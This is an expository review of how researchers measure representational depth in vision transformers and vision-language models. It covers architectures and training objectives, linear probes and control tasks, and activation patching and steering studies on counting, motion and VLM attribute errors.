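# Measuring representational depth in vision and multimodal models

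## Vision models, their layers, and the meaning of representational depth

A vision model is a neural network that turns the pixels of an image or video into lists of numbers, called vectors. A series of layers transforms these vectors until they can be used for a task, such as naming an object or answering a question about a photograph. Representational depth is how abstract, structured or categorical the content of the vectors is. A vector that is much the same for a photograph, a sketch and a statue of a horse has more depth than one that records only the colours in one corner of a photograph. Training, not an engineer, determines what the vectors record, so researchers have to find out afterwards by measurement.

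### One image through a vision transformer

Most current vision models are vision transformers (ViTs), which *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced. For example, a ViT can divide a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, 14 across and 14 down. Each patch holds 768 numbers, three colour values for each of its 256 pixels, and a learned matrix converts them into a vector. In ViT-Base, the smallest of the original models, that vector also has 768 entries. The network adds a learned position code to each vector, because the vector doesn't otherwise indicate where the patch came from. It also puts an extra vector, the CLS token, at the front. This token starts out identical for every image and gathers information about the whole image as it passes through the layers.

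These 197 vectors pass through 12 layers, each with two steps. In the attention step, every vector receives a weighted mixture of information from all the others, with weights that the network computes from the vectors themselves, so a patch of ear can take in something from a patch of tail on the far side of the image. In the other step a small network, the MLP, processes each vector on its own. Both steps add their result to the vector and do not overwrite it:

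z′ = z + Attention(LN(z))

z_next = z′ + MLP(LN(z′))

Here z stands for the vectors entering the layer and LN for a rescaling. Because each layer adds its updates to the vectors it receives, a patch vector at layer 12 is the original patch vector plus 24 updates, and traces of colour and texture can survive alongside what later layers add. A final classifier takes only the CLS token as input and scores each possible label.

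An activation is the vector that a network computes at a given layer for a given input or patch. For the dog photograph, ViT-Base computes 197 × 768 = 151,296 numbers at every layer, about as many as the 150,528 colour values in the photograph. The layers therefore do not have to compress the image into fewer numbers, and they mostly change how its information is arranged. Little of that arrangement is built in. At the start of training, the position codes contain no information about which patches are neighbours, so the network has to learn every spatial relation from data.

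"The activation at layer 8" can refer to several things. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, count eight intermediate results that researchers could study inside each layer. They can also choose between the CLS token, the individual patches and an average over patches. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), whose *Prisma* is a toolkit for examining the internals of vision transformers, described one model's activations with a large learned dictionary. In later layers, the CLS token used more of its dictionary's entries, while the patches used fewer. The researchers interpret this as a sign that information moves from the patches into the CLS token.

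### From patches to visual tokens

A vision-language model (VLM) takes both images and text as input. The usual design comes from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the model LLaVA. LLaVA runs an image through a pretrained vision transformer and multiplies the resulting patch vectors Z by a learned matrix W to get H = WZ. The vectors in H, called visual tokens, have the same length as the language model's word vectors. The language model passes them through its layers in one sequence with the words of the user's question. In the later LLaVA-1.5, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024), 576 patch vectors of 1,024 numbers become 576 visual tokens of 5,120 numbers. The extra length adds no information about the image, because each token is computed from only the 1,024 numbers in its patch vector.

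Training had two stages. The first adjusted only W, using 595,000 captioned images. The second adjusted W and the language model together, using 158,000 examples of questions, descriptions and reasoning about images for the chatbot version. The image encoder stayed frozen throughout, so the language model, however capable, cannot use image information that is missing from the encoder's output vectors. A VLM therefore also has two stacks of layers in which to look for representational depth, and their training was very different.

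### The model families and their training objectives

A network's training task shapes what information its vectors keep. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained the original ViTs to sort labeled images into fixed sets of up to 21,000 categories. To succeed at this task, a supervised ViT has to separate the categories by its last layer.

To train CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with accompanying text and jointly trained an image encoder and a text encoder. For a batch of N pairs, training pulls together the image and text vectors of the N true pairs and pushes apart those of the N² − N false pairs, which number over a billion at their batch size of 32,768. Captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and a network can do well at this task without keeping information about what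 they omit.

Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained DINOv2 on images without labels or text. They used self-distillation, in which a "student" network learns to match the output of a "teacher" whose weights are a running average of the student's own. The two networks receive different crops of the same image, and the student learns to match the teacher's output for the CLS token. It also learns to match the teacher's output for patches hidden from the student. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) scaled the method up in *DINOv3* to 6.7 billion parameters, 40 layers and about 1.7 billion images.

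The masked autoencoder (MAE) fills in missing pixels. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) hid 75% of the patches, ran the encoder on the remaining 49, and had a small second network, the decoder, rebuild the hidden ones. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a model on more than a million hours of video to predict the vectors of the hidden parts instead of their pixels. They argue that predicting pixels forces a network to model unpredictable details, such as the exact position of each blade of grass, and that predicting vectors lets it leave these out while keeping the path of a moving object.

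LLaVA-type VLMs learn to produce an answer word by word. Their encoders usually come from the CLIP family, so the models combine a caption-matching objective with a later language objective.

### Abstract, categorical, structured

Representational depth covers three properties, and a representation can have any one of them without the others. People often use "abstract", "semantic" and "high-level" interchangeably.

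A representation is abstract to the extent that it stays stable when an image's appearance changes but its content does not. If f(x) is the activation that image x produces, t(x) is the same content under new lighting, pose or style, and y is an image with different content, then an abstract representation is one where the distance from f(x) to f(t(x)) is small compared with the distance from f(x) to f(y). The comparison with y is needed because a network that produced the same vector for every image would be perfectly stable but useless. Abstraction also depends on which changes are considered, since a representation may stay stable when the lighting changes but not when a photograph is replaced by a drawing.

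A representation is categorical when it groups inputs into kinds with boundaries between them. If a series of images turns a cat into a dog in twenty equal steps, the activation in a categorical representation barely changes over most of the series and jumps somewhere in the middle. If the activation changes evenly throughout, there is no boundary, even if the representation places cats and dogs far apart.

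A representation is structured when it is built from parts, objects and the relations between them, so that one piece can change while the rest stays the same. A structured activation can distinguish a cube on a ball from a ball on a cube because it encodes which object is on top, rather than only that there is a cube, a ball and one on top of the other.

Simple made-up codes show how the properties separate:

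| Code | Abstract | Categorical | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number for how full a glass is, the same under any lighting, camera angle or style of glass | yes | no, it varies smoothly | no, it has no parts |
| "Bright" or "dark", depending on whether average brightness passes a threshold | no, switching on a lamp flips it | yes | no |
| A list of every coloured fragment in view, with its exact shade and its exact distance and angle from each neighbour | no, every entry shifts with light and viewpoint | no, all values are continuous | yes |

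Oquab and colleagues reduced the patch vectors of related images to their three main directions of variation and displayed those as colours. Matching parts got matching colours despite changes of pose and style, and even across different objects. This is good evidence of some abstraction. It also suggests that the vectors distinguish parts, which a structured representation needs, but it does not show whether they encode relations between parts, and smooth colour maps cannot reveal whether there are boundaries.

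The properties can also respond differently to the same change in training. In long DINOv3 training runs, Siméoni and colleagues found that accuracy at classifying whole images kept rising, while accuracy at outlining objects, which depends on the patches, fell after about 200,000 steps. Their remedy, Gram anchoring, measures the similarity between every pair of patches in an image and penalises the network when these similarities drift from those of an earlier checkpoint. The patch vectors can change as long as the similarities between them are preserved. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) tested a variant of this remedy that starts from a DINO checkpoint. In a smaller ViT, the variant made it much easier to match the same spot across two views of a scene, but had mixed effects on how well appearance could be read from the vectors. In a larger ViT, it helped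 with appearance in the later layers but did not consistently help with matching. Preserving patch similarities within an image therefore does not guarantee that the vectors are stable across views or record appearance faithfully, so each property needs a separate test.

### Layers, distance and the assumption about later layers

"Depth" has two other common meanings in this field, and both cause confusion. One is position in the stack of layers. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) cites work on "Concept Depth", the number of layers a language model needs before it can handle an idea, and some papers on VLMs use "representation depth" to mean the layer that supplies the vectors. The other is distance in a scene. In the DINOv3 paper, "depth estimation" means judging how far each point is from the camera. A network could do this very well with vectors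 that are neither abstract nor categorical.

The use of "depth" to mean a layer's position in the network is the troublesome one, because many researchers assume that later layers have more representational depth. *Seeing Before Answering* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual account, in which early layers hold local spatial structure and later ones hold objects and meanings. This account is sensible because each layer builds on the one before, so anything that takes many steps to compute can appear only in later layers. But the last layers also have to serve the training objective, which may require something else. *Vertical Fusion* (2026) adds that the progression is strong in convolutional networks, an older design, and much weaker in vision transformers.

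In the MAE experiments, the usefulness of the encoder's last layer for recognising objects depended on the decoder that came after it. Kaiming He and colleagues kept the encoder at 24 layers and varied the number of layers in the decoder. A simple classifier reading the output of layer 24 reached 65.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, when the decoder had one layer, and 73.5% when it had eight. They suggest that the last layers before the pixels specialise in reconstruction, so if the decoder is too short to do that work, the end of the encoder has to do it.

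CLIP-style training has a similar effect. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a large encoder to match images with captions, then tested each layer separately. Middle layers rivalled DINOv2 at detecting objects and judging distance, but performance fell quickly in layers closer to the output. The researchers estimate that a smaller version of the model uses about six final layers to assemble the single vector that training compares with the caption.

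Odonnat and colleagues ran nearly 90,000 tests on 18 sets of images and 15 models (supervised ViTs, DINOv2, DINOv3 and AIMv2, a family trained to predict images piece by piece). The final layer gave the best result more often than any other, which supports the common assumption, but middle layers did clearly better on Quickdraw, a collection of doodles. When classifiers were trained on clean images and tested on blurred or noisy ones, the best layer moved earlier as the blur or noise increased. This counts against the assumption, because the last layers should withstand such changes best if they are the most abstract. These results need some caution, since picking the best of many locations after seeing the test scores will always show some gain over a fixed one.

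The same caution applies to VLMs. LLaVA-type models use one encoder layer by default, normally the second to last. Liu, Yang and colleagues found that another layer did better in 13 of 14 combinations of model and task, but the default lost at most 3.3 percentage points. For one of their two models, the best layer was usually the last, so the default was often too early.

Inside the language model the pattern is much stronger. In *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) gave VLMs multiple-choice questions about what an image showed and shuffled which letter stood for which class. For the activation at the last token of the prompt, they measured the share of nearest neighbours that came from images of the same class. In LLaVA this share peaked at 0.9 in layer 12, about 40% of the way through. It later fell below 0.4, as activations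 in the last layers regrouped by the answer letter the model had to output.

*LAYERSCOPE* (Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compared seven video and multimodal models, including V-JEPA 2, and found that middle layers can outperform the final one. No single measure of how the vectors are spread out reliably identified the best layer.

Most of these studies rank layers by how well they serve a task, which is different from ranking them by representational depth. A middle layer may be best for tracing the outline of a dog because it is less abstract and still holds the exact edges. The results show that a layer's number cannot replace measuring its representational depth, but they do not rank the layers by abstraction, structure or category.

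### Why the answers are not enough

Correct answers alone don't show what a network's layers represent. A model could name dogs correctly in photographs, paintings and fog without having an abstract representation of dogs. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues point out that benchmarking treats the inside of a model as a black box, and that two networks can give the same answers while being organised differently inside.

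One reason is that any test is finite. If nearly all the dogs in a test set stand on grass, a network that responds to grass will score about as well as one that responds to dogs. More test images can expose that problem. The other reason is that different representations can produce identical scores for every possible image. Suppose a network computes its final scores by multiplying an activation z by a matrix V. A second network could compute Az instead, where A is any invertible matrix, and multiply it by VA⁻¹ to get the same scores. Yet A can stretch some directions and shrink others, so that two photographs of one dog lie close together in the first network and far apart in the second. By the distance definition above, one representation is then more abstract than the other, but comparing the networks' outputs could not reveal the difference.

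Researchers study a model's activations directly. They train probes, which are small classifiers, to predict a chosen property from the activations of a frozen layer. They also use activation patching, in which they swap activations between two runs to see whether the output changes.

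## What a probe can decode from a layer

Alain and Bengio introduced the linear probe, the simplest common kind of probe, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They compared it to a thermometer because it takes measurements at many places in a network without affecting the network. If a probe trained on one layer can predict a property of new images, such as which animal they show, that property is decodable from the layer by that kind of probe.

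### Training a linear probe

Suppose the property is which of ten animals a photograph shows, and the network is a ViT-Base. The researcher freezes the network so that its weights can't change, runs several thousand labelled photographs through it, and stores one activation h per photograph from a chosen layer. This is usually the CLS token or the average of the patch vectors. The probe converts h into ten probabilities:

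p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here W is a matrix of 10 rows and 768 columns, and b is a list of ten numbers. Each row of W gives one animal's score as a weighted sum of the entries in h, and the softmax turns the ten scores into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the average of −log p for the correct animal. This problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local solution. The researcher measures accuracy on photographs not used in training, and repeats the procedure at every layer with a new W and b. The resulting series of accuracies is called a layer profile. For a continuous property, such as speed, the probe's prediction is Wh + b itself. Some probes take two patches at once, which is useful for studying objects.

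Alain and Bengio trained probes to predict the 1,000 ImageNet classes from the activations of ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The probes' error was 99% on the pixels, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the sixteenth, falling at almost every step. The activations also grew from 256 to 2,048 entries, which gave the later probes more weights to fit. But the error also fell where the number of entries stayed the same, for example from 77% to 51% over six blocks with 1,024 entries each, so the extra weights can't explain the whole trend.

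### Why accuracy can rise while information falls

It is tempting to conclude that the later layers of ResNet-50 know more about the image. They can't, because each layer computes its output only from the layer before. If Y is the correct label and h₁ and h₂ are the activations at two successive layers, the data processing inequality states that

I(Y; h₂) ≤ I(Y; h₁)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Alain and Bengio use the example of a photograph of the savannah that may contain a lion. The answer is worth at most one bit, and whatever the photograph reveals about it is already in the pixels. The network's weights contain general knowledge of what lions look like, but nothing about this particular photograph. Its layers can only preserve the information or lose some of it.

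A linear probe can do better on a later layer even when that layer holds less information. Let a and b be the brightness of two patches, each either 0 or 1, and let the label be whether they differ. A linear probe on the pair (a, b) gets at most three of the four combinations right, because no straight line separates (0,1) and (1,0) from (0,0) and (1,1). If the next layer computes only |a − b|, a linear probe on that layer gets all four right, even though the layer no longer distinguishes (0,1) from (1,0).

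Badger (2022), in *Depth and Representation in Vision Models*, showed a similar loss in ResNet-50. Badger started from random pixels and adjusted them until they produced nearly the same activation at a chosen layer as a photograph of a dalmatian. For early layers, the resulting image was almost a copy of the photograph. For the last two of the network's five stages, the image still had a dog's head and nostrils, but the spots were in a different pattern. Very different images can therefore produce almost the same activation at these stages. Tiny differences between activations might still encode the true spots, but they would be hard to extract. Alain and Bengio's probes also predicted the class most accurately at these last stages.

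A probe's accuracy measures how accessible a property is to a particular kind of classifier. When a linear probe's accuracy rises with depth, the layers are putting the property into a form that a linear classifier can use.

### Checks on a probe's score

The simplest check on a probe's accuracy is to compare it with the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) trained probes on a ViT-Base to detect whether an image patch contains part of an outline that people had marked. Only 34% of the test patches did, so always guessing "no" would be right 66% of the time. The best linear probe reached 80%, only 14 percentage points higher. Sanghavi's main measure was average precision, which scores how well a probe ranks outline patches above the others. A random ranking would score about 0.34.

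A second check is to probe an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. Sanghavi's probes scored about 0.60 on most layers of an untrained ViT and 0.83 on the best layer of the trained one. Much of the improvement over a random ranking therefore doesn't require training the network. Alain and Bengio saw the same effect in a small network for handwritten digits, where passing the images through untrained layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Random layers can help because they mix the pixels in many nonlinear ways, and some of the mixtures happen to suit the probe.

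The probe's own capacity is harder to deal with. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a large enough probe with enough data can learn any task from an activation that preserves everything about the input. A high score might then show only that the probe is good at learning. To measure this, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the probe to predict it. The labels have no pattern, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

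"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes that predict parts of speech from ELMo, an early language network. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on a control task in which each word was assigned a random tag. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its extra tenth of a point on the real task could easily come from its greater ability to memorise. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units kept accuracy at 97.2% and raised selectivity to 16.6, while dropout, the usual way of restraining such probes, did not reliably help.

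The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes control tasks more generally, as random labels for any kind of input. If every photograph gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new photographs, so the control score will be near chance however large the probe is. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels between whole sequences, and control accuracy on one task stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, where guessing gives 50%. This kind of control can expose a leak between training and test data, but measuring memorisation requires attaching the random labels to something that appears in both, as words do in text.

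An invented visual example uses photographs of 100 toys, each taken from 50 angles. Half the toys have wheels, and the real task is to predict whether a toy has them. In the control task, a coin toss decides each toy's label. Both probes train on 40 photographs of every toy and are tested on the other ten.

At layer A, the probe scores 92% on wheels and 80% on the coin-toss labels. It can get 80% just by recognising individual toys and memorising their labels, so much of the 92% might also come from memorisation. At layer B, it scores 88% on wheels and 55% on the coin-toss labels, barely above guessing. Memorisation can contribute little there, so most of the 88% must come from something that wheeled toys have in common.

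Layer A has the higher accuracy but is the weaker evidence, because its selectivity is 12 points, against 33 for the other layer. Part of that difference arises because layer A's control score of 80% limits its selectivity to 20 points. But layer A also reaches a smaller share of its maximum, 60% against 73%. Wheels could still be just as decodable at layer A. A better experiment would test both probes on toys absent from training, where memorised labels are useless.

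Hewitt and Liang found that a probe on ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than one on its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but less selective, 26.0 against 31.4. They suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words, which helps a probe to memorise.

This explanation also means that the control score depends on the layer as well as the probe, which is a weakness in the method. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes this objection. Its method prompts a language model instead of training a separate classifier. It scored 74.5% on a control task, which made it look unselective, although another of the paper's tests had suggested the opposite. Activations can help with the control task even when the labels are random, because an activation that identifies the word makes its label easy to learn. Selectivity is therefore a useful warning sign but not a clean measure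 of the probe's contribution. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that has to memorise needs a longer message, and the method requires less tuning of the probe.

Researchers can also compare probes of different sizes. Sanghavi predicted each patch's distance from the camera using a linear probe with 769 parameters and a larger probe with about 197,000. The larger probe could in principle match the smaller one, but its best average error was slightly higher, 0.92 metres against 0.875, probably because it overfitted the 675 training images. Decoding distance well therefore did not require a powerful probe.

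### Motion and physics in video models

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) probed V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE V2, a video version of the masked autoencoder. They used matched pairs of videos, one physically possible and one showing an impossible event, such as an object vanishing or a cube turning into a cone. They trained a linear probe to classify each video as possible or impossible from the average of all the patch vectors at one layer.

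In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, accuracy was near 50% in the early layers and jumped to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through. It was highest in the middle third and then declined towards the output. The largest VideoMAE V2 showed a similar jump, but the smaller ones did not show it reliably. Within each model the activations have the same length at every layer, so the probe's capacity can't explain the jump. Accuracy did not jump in this way for counting objects or recognising ImageNet classes, but it did for detecting videos with shuffled frames, which also depends on the order of events.

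To separate the components of motion, the researchers generated 392 videos of a rolling ball with eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting positions. Speed was decodable from the first layers, but direction became reliably decodable only at the jump, which fell between layers 7 and 8 in the 24-layer V-JEPA 2. Earlier layers contained some information about direction, but it was scattered across patches and tied to particular places in the frame. The jump made this information easier to use. Direction became decodable from individual patches, and at about the same point, a probe trained on one half of the frame began to work on the other half.

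Two properties can become decodable together without being encoded in the same way. Joseph and colleagues compared the directions in activation space that their probes used for impossible events and for the ball's direction of motion. The overlap was 7% to 13%, about what random directions would give. They also trained a probe for motion, removed the direction it used, and repeated the process. Motion remained decodable until they had removed 40 to 50 directions, so a single probe used only one of many directions from which motion could be decoded.

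The study also shows that a powerful probe can make a layer seem to encode more than it does. When Joseph and colleagues trained a large prediction network on each layer instead of a linear probe, the middle layers were still best, but even the first layer did well. They suggest that the prediction network was learning the physics itself rather than decoding it from the layer.

### Outlines and distance in image models

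Sanghavi probed the patch embeddings (labelled layer 0) and all 12 layers of a ViT-Base trained only to classify images. The outline results are scores, where higher is better, and the distance results are errors, where lower is better.

| Layer | Outlines, trained | Outlines, untrained | Distance error, trained | Distance error, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.456 | 0.392 | 1.13 m | 1.20 m |
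| 5 | 0.833 | 0.601 | 0.875 m | 1.11 m |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.599 | 0.875 m | 1.12 m |
| 12 | 0.617 | 0.593 | 0.99 m | 1.09 m |

Sanghavi concludes that probes decode distance best two to three layers after outlines, because distance depends on cues from the whole scene. He compares this with the order of processing in the visual cortex. The peaks are weak evidence for this delay, since the distance error is the same at layers 5 and 8. The earlier layers support a shorter delay. By layer 3 the outline score is already 0.817, close to its maximum, while the distance error is still 1.08 metres and drops to 0.89 metres at layer 4.

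The decline at the end is much clearer. By layer 12, outlines were hardly easier to decode than they were from an untrained network. The last layer prepares the activations for choosing a class label, and the exact position of an outline does little to help with that.

Perception Encoder, the caption-trained model whose middle layers rivalled DINOv2, has the same kind of profile on a larger scale. Bolya and colleagues found that layer 32 of 50 was best for tracking objects through a video, scoring 56.8 against 42.8 at the last layer. Layer 44 was best for labelling every pixel with a category (41.5 against 38.6), and layer 39 was best for judging distance (an error of 0.249 against 0.309). The tracking test matches patch vectors between frames without any training, while the distance test uses a trained decoder more powerful than a linear probe, so some of the differences between tasks may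 come from the readout.

Tracking probably peaks early because attention changes after layer 32. Up to that layer, patches mostly attend to their surroundings. From layer 33 on, a few background patches become hubs that every other patch attends to, and these hubs collect information about the whole image. A trained decoder can use the hubs, but matching patches between frames depends on local detail and can't.

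Further training can move these peaks. Bolya and colleagues connected the encoder to a language model and trained the two together on questions, captions and documents. Afterwards, the last layer worked best for every type of language task they tested, including locating a described object in an image, although the training data had no examples of that task. The ability was already present in the middle layers, and the new training brought it to the output.

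Odonnat and colleagues saw something similar when they probed a pretrained model before and after fine-tuning. When the new images were very different from the original training data, accuracy peaked in the middle layers before fine-tuning but rose steadily to the last layer afterward. This helps explain why Alain and Bengio found such a regular rise in ResNet-50, since they probed for the same classes it was trained to recognize. The position of a peak depends heavily on how closely the probed property matches the training objective, so it can't be taken as a fixed stage of visual processing.

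The study by Odonnat and colleagues also shows that a layer number alone doesn't identify the best place to probe. Of the eight intermediate results they tested inside each layer, the one in the middle of the MLP was part of the best combination in 64.8% of 270 pairings of model and dataset. The layer's final output, which most researchers probe, was part of it in only 5.9%. But the vectors in the middle of the MLP are generally wider. In a ViT-Base, they have 3,072 entries instead of 768, so a linear probe there has four times as many weights, which may explain part of its advantage. Separating the effect of location from that of width would require a comparison at equal width.

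### Simple features in later layers

In *Levels of Representation in a Deep Learning Model of Categorization*, Guest and Love (2019) tested whether shapes and objects replace lines and colours in later layers. They showed Inception-v3, a convolutional network trained to classify photographs, 81 images of striped patches that differed in the angle and spacing of the stripes. At every layer, the two main directions of variation in the activations corresponded to angle and spacing, so these simple features were still present in the later layers.

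Guest and Love then put a striped patch on the left of one image and compared the activation it produced with those produced by all 81 patches placed on the right. If a layer represents the stripes precisely, the closest match should be the identical patch. The match improved in later layers, and they concluded that the network resembles an inverted pyramid, with later layers representing a wider range of features than early ones.

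This result counts against the idea that simple features fade as complex ones appear. It is weaker evidence that later layers represent angle more precisely in general, because the test also requires the activation to stay similar when the patch moves. An early layer could record the exact angle of stripes on the left and still fail if different entries of its activation respond to stripes on the right. Later layers clearly had a better description of the stripes that did not depend on their position, which is a form of abstraction, so the result partly supports the claim that later layers are more abstract. Another test from the same study gives similar support. When one object matched a target in colour and another matched it in shape, early layers placed the target closer to the colour match, and later layers placed it closer to the shape match.

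More recent studies have also found that features become less dependent on position, but not that decoding improves steadily up to the last layer. In V-JEPA 2, the direction of motion became decodable across the frame a third of the way through, similar to Guest and Love's result with stripes. But probes for impossible events did worse towards the output, and in Sanghavi's ViT the outlines were much harder to decode at layer 12 than at layer 5. DINOv2 is a partial exception, since Bolya and colleagues found that the last layer of a large version was its best for tracking. These studies used different networks, properties and readouts, so they don't directly replicate the 2019 experiment. But they suggest that a simple feature can become more abstract over the first part of a network and then harder to decode near the end, if the training objective doesn't require it there.

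## Whether the model uses what can be decoded

A probe can show that a property is decodable from a layer, but later layers may not use it. A network uses a representation if changing the representation changes the output as a change in the property itself would. Suppose an activation encodes the number of objects in an image, f, and the correct output for that number is g(f). If a researcher edits the activation to encode f + δ, the output should become g(f + δ). Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, call a probe intervention-faithful to the extent that its direction passes this test. A direction doesn't pass if editing along it only makes the output worse, because damage to almost any part of a network can do that.

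Philosophers disagree about what makes an internal state a representation. Cao (2022), in *What are representations for?*, distinguishes activation patterns that vary with some variable, which a probe detects, from anything that plays a particular functional role, such as carrying information for a user. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, classify Cao's position as pragmatist about both the physical states that carry content and the content itself. A practical criterion similar to Cao's view is that a network represents a property only if the property is both reliably decodable and causally effective. Testing whether it is causally effective requires an intervention.

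### Patching and steering

Activation patching starts with two inputs that differ in one fact, for example an image of two squares and a copy with one square erased. The researcher runs the network on the first image, called the clean input, and stores its activations. The researcher then runs it on the second image, called the corrupted input, but replaces one activation with the stored one and lets the remaining layers continue from there. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) measures the result with the logit difference, LD, which is the network's score for the clean answer minus its score for the corrupted answer. The share of the original difference that the patch restores is

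recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

If the difference is +6 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and +1 after patching, the patch has reversed half of the drop.

The result of activation patching depends on which tokens' activations the researcher replaces. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) studied nine VLMs on questions where the image conflicted with what the language model would otherwise predict. Patching only the last token, the usual method for language models, left 90% to 98% of the answers unchanged. Patching the whole sequence had much larger effects. Patching only the text tokens changed at most 2% of answers, while in three larger models patching only the image tokens reproduced the full effect. A researcher who had patched only the last token could have wrongly concluded that the layer did not matter.

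Steering changes an activation h along a single direction v of length 1. The researcher can add a multiple of the direction, or remove whatever part of h lies along it:

h′ = h + αv

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Researchers can also replace only the component along the probe's direction with the corresponding component from another image. Sanghavi designed such a test for distance from the camera, which leaves the other 767 dimensions unchanged. The control for removing the component was to repeat the removal with ten random directions. If removing those does as much damage, the effect has little to do with distance.

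### A vision transformer that counts

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probing and patching in a ViT-B/32, a 12-layer vision transformer with patches of 32 by 32 pixels. They fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet to count from 1 to 10. Their 1,000 images, 100 for each count, contained black squares one patch in size and rectangles three patches long. The objects lined up with the patch grid, so every patch was either full or empty. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training and test images.

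In the basic experiment, the clean image contained objects A and B, and the network answered 2. The corrupted image contained only A, and the network answered 1. When Huang and Chang copied the activation of B into the one-object run, the answer changed from 1 to 2. When they copied the activations of empty patches over those of B in the two-object run, it changed from 2 to 1. Both interventions worked only in early layers, where they have the same effect as adding or removing an object before the network has counted.

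The more surprising result concerns object A, which is in both images. Huang and Chang replaced A's activation in the one-object run with its activation from the two-object run. In the middle layers, this patch changed the answer to 2, even though the image still had one object. The reverse patch changed the answer from 2 to 1. A's middle-layer activation must therefore contain information about the rest of the image that affects the answer.

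They also trained linear probes to predict the total count from a single object patch, a single background patch or the CLS token.

| | Early layers | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding the count from an object patch | poor | weak but improving | above 90% |
| Patching object A | no change | changes the answer | no change |
| Decoding the count from the CLS token | poor | rises above 90% | above 90% |
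| Patching the CLS token | no change | no change | changes the answer |

The tokens that affect the model's answer are not always the ones from which a probe can decode the count. In the middle layers, object patches affect the answer even though a probe can barely decode the count from them. The CLS token has no effect in these layers, although a probe decodes the count from it very well. In the final layers, the count is easy to decode from the object patches, but replacing them does not change the answer.

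A ViT's classifier uses only the CLS token, so information in the patch tokens cannot reach the output after the last attention step. But the patch tokens lose their effect before that point. In an example with four objects, patching the activations of these tokens no longer had any lasting effect in the last three layers, although attention could still have moved information out of them.

Huang and Chang's preliminary explanation is that attention in the middle layers is still moving information from the object patches to the CLS token. A change to an object patch can therefore affect the answer, while later attention can undo a change to the CLS token. By the final layers this transfer has ended, the CLS token holds the answer, and the model no longer uses the count that remains in the patches.

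The weak decoding in the middle layers calls for caution because each probe used one vector with 768 entries and only about 750 training images, so it could have missed a count that was present in a nonlinear form or spread over several patches. However, the larger examples suggest that the middle patches don't hold an exact count. When the clean image had four objects and the corrupted image had only the rectangle, patching the rectangle's activation changed the answer from 1 to 2, not to 4. Also patching one square's activation raised the answer to 3 in two layers, but patching the rectangle and any two squares never produced 4.

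Huang and Chang found the same general pattern in 20 image pairs, all with one fine-tuned checkpoint. In photographs, objects overlap and share patches, and a network trained for a different task may move its information at different layers. The study shows that a probe's accuracy across layers can be a poor guide to where the model uses the decoded information, but it doesn't establish how often this happens in ordinary vision models.

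### VLM errors that arise after encoding

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a VLM answers wrongly despite having encoded the information for the right answer. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B for the colour, material or shape of an object in a photograph, with a fixed list of possible answers. The 6,074 photographs came from a collection in which people had marked objects and their attributes.

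The VELens probe takes the visual tokens inside the marked region and passes them through the language model's output layer, which normally scores possible next words. This ranks the whole vocabulary for each token. If the object is a red traffic light, the token's score is the share of other colour words that rank below "red". A logistic regression combines the scores from all layers to predict whether there is evidence for red. The visual tokens come before the question in the sequence, so their activations depend only on the image. A second probe tests for evidence of the object itself. The best combination of probes reached an area under the curve of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

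The probes found evidence for both the object and the correct attribute in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Some of these detections could be false, so Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower bound. They added noise to the object and measured how often the probes then found no evidence. They assume that when the information really is missing, the probes find nothing at least that often. This gives

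share of errors with encoded evidence ≥ 1 − N / N_noise

where N is the share of errors in which the probes find no evidence in the original image, and N_noise is the share with the noisy image. The bounds are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. For LLaVA, N is 15.6%, so the bound implies that N_noise was about 69%.

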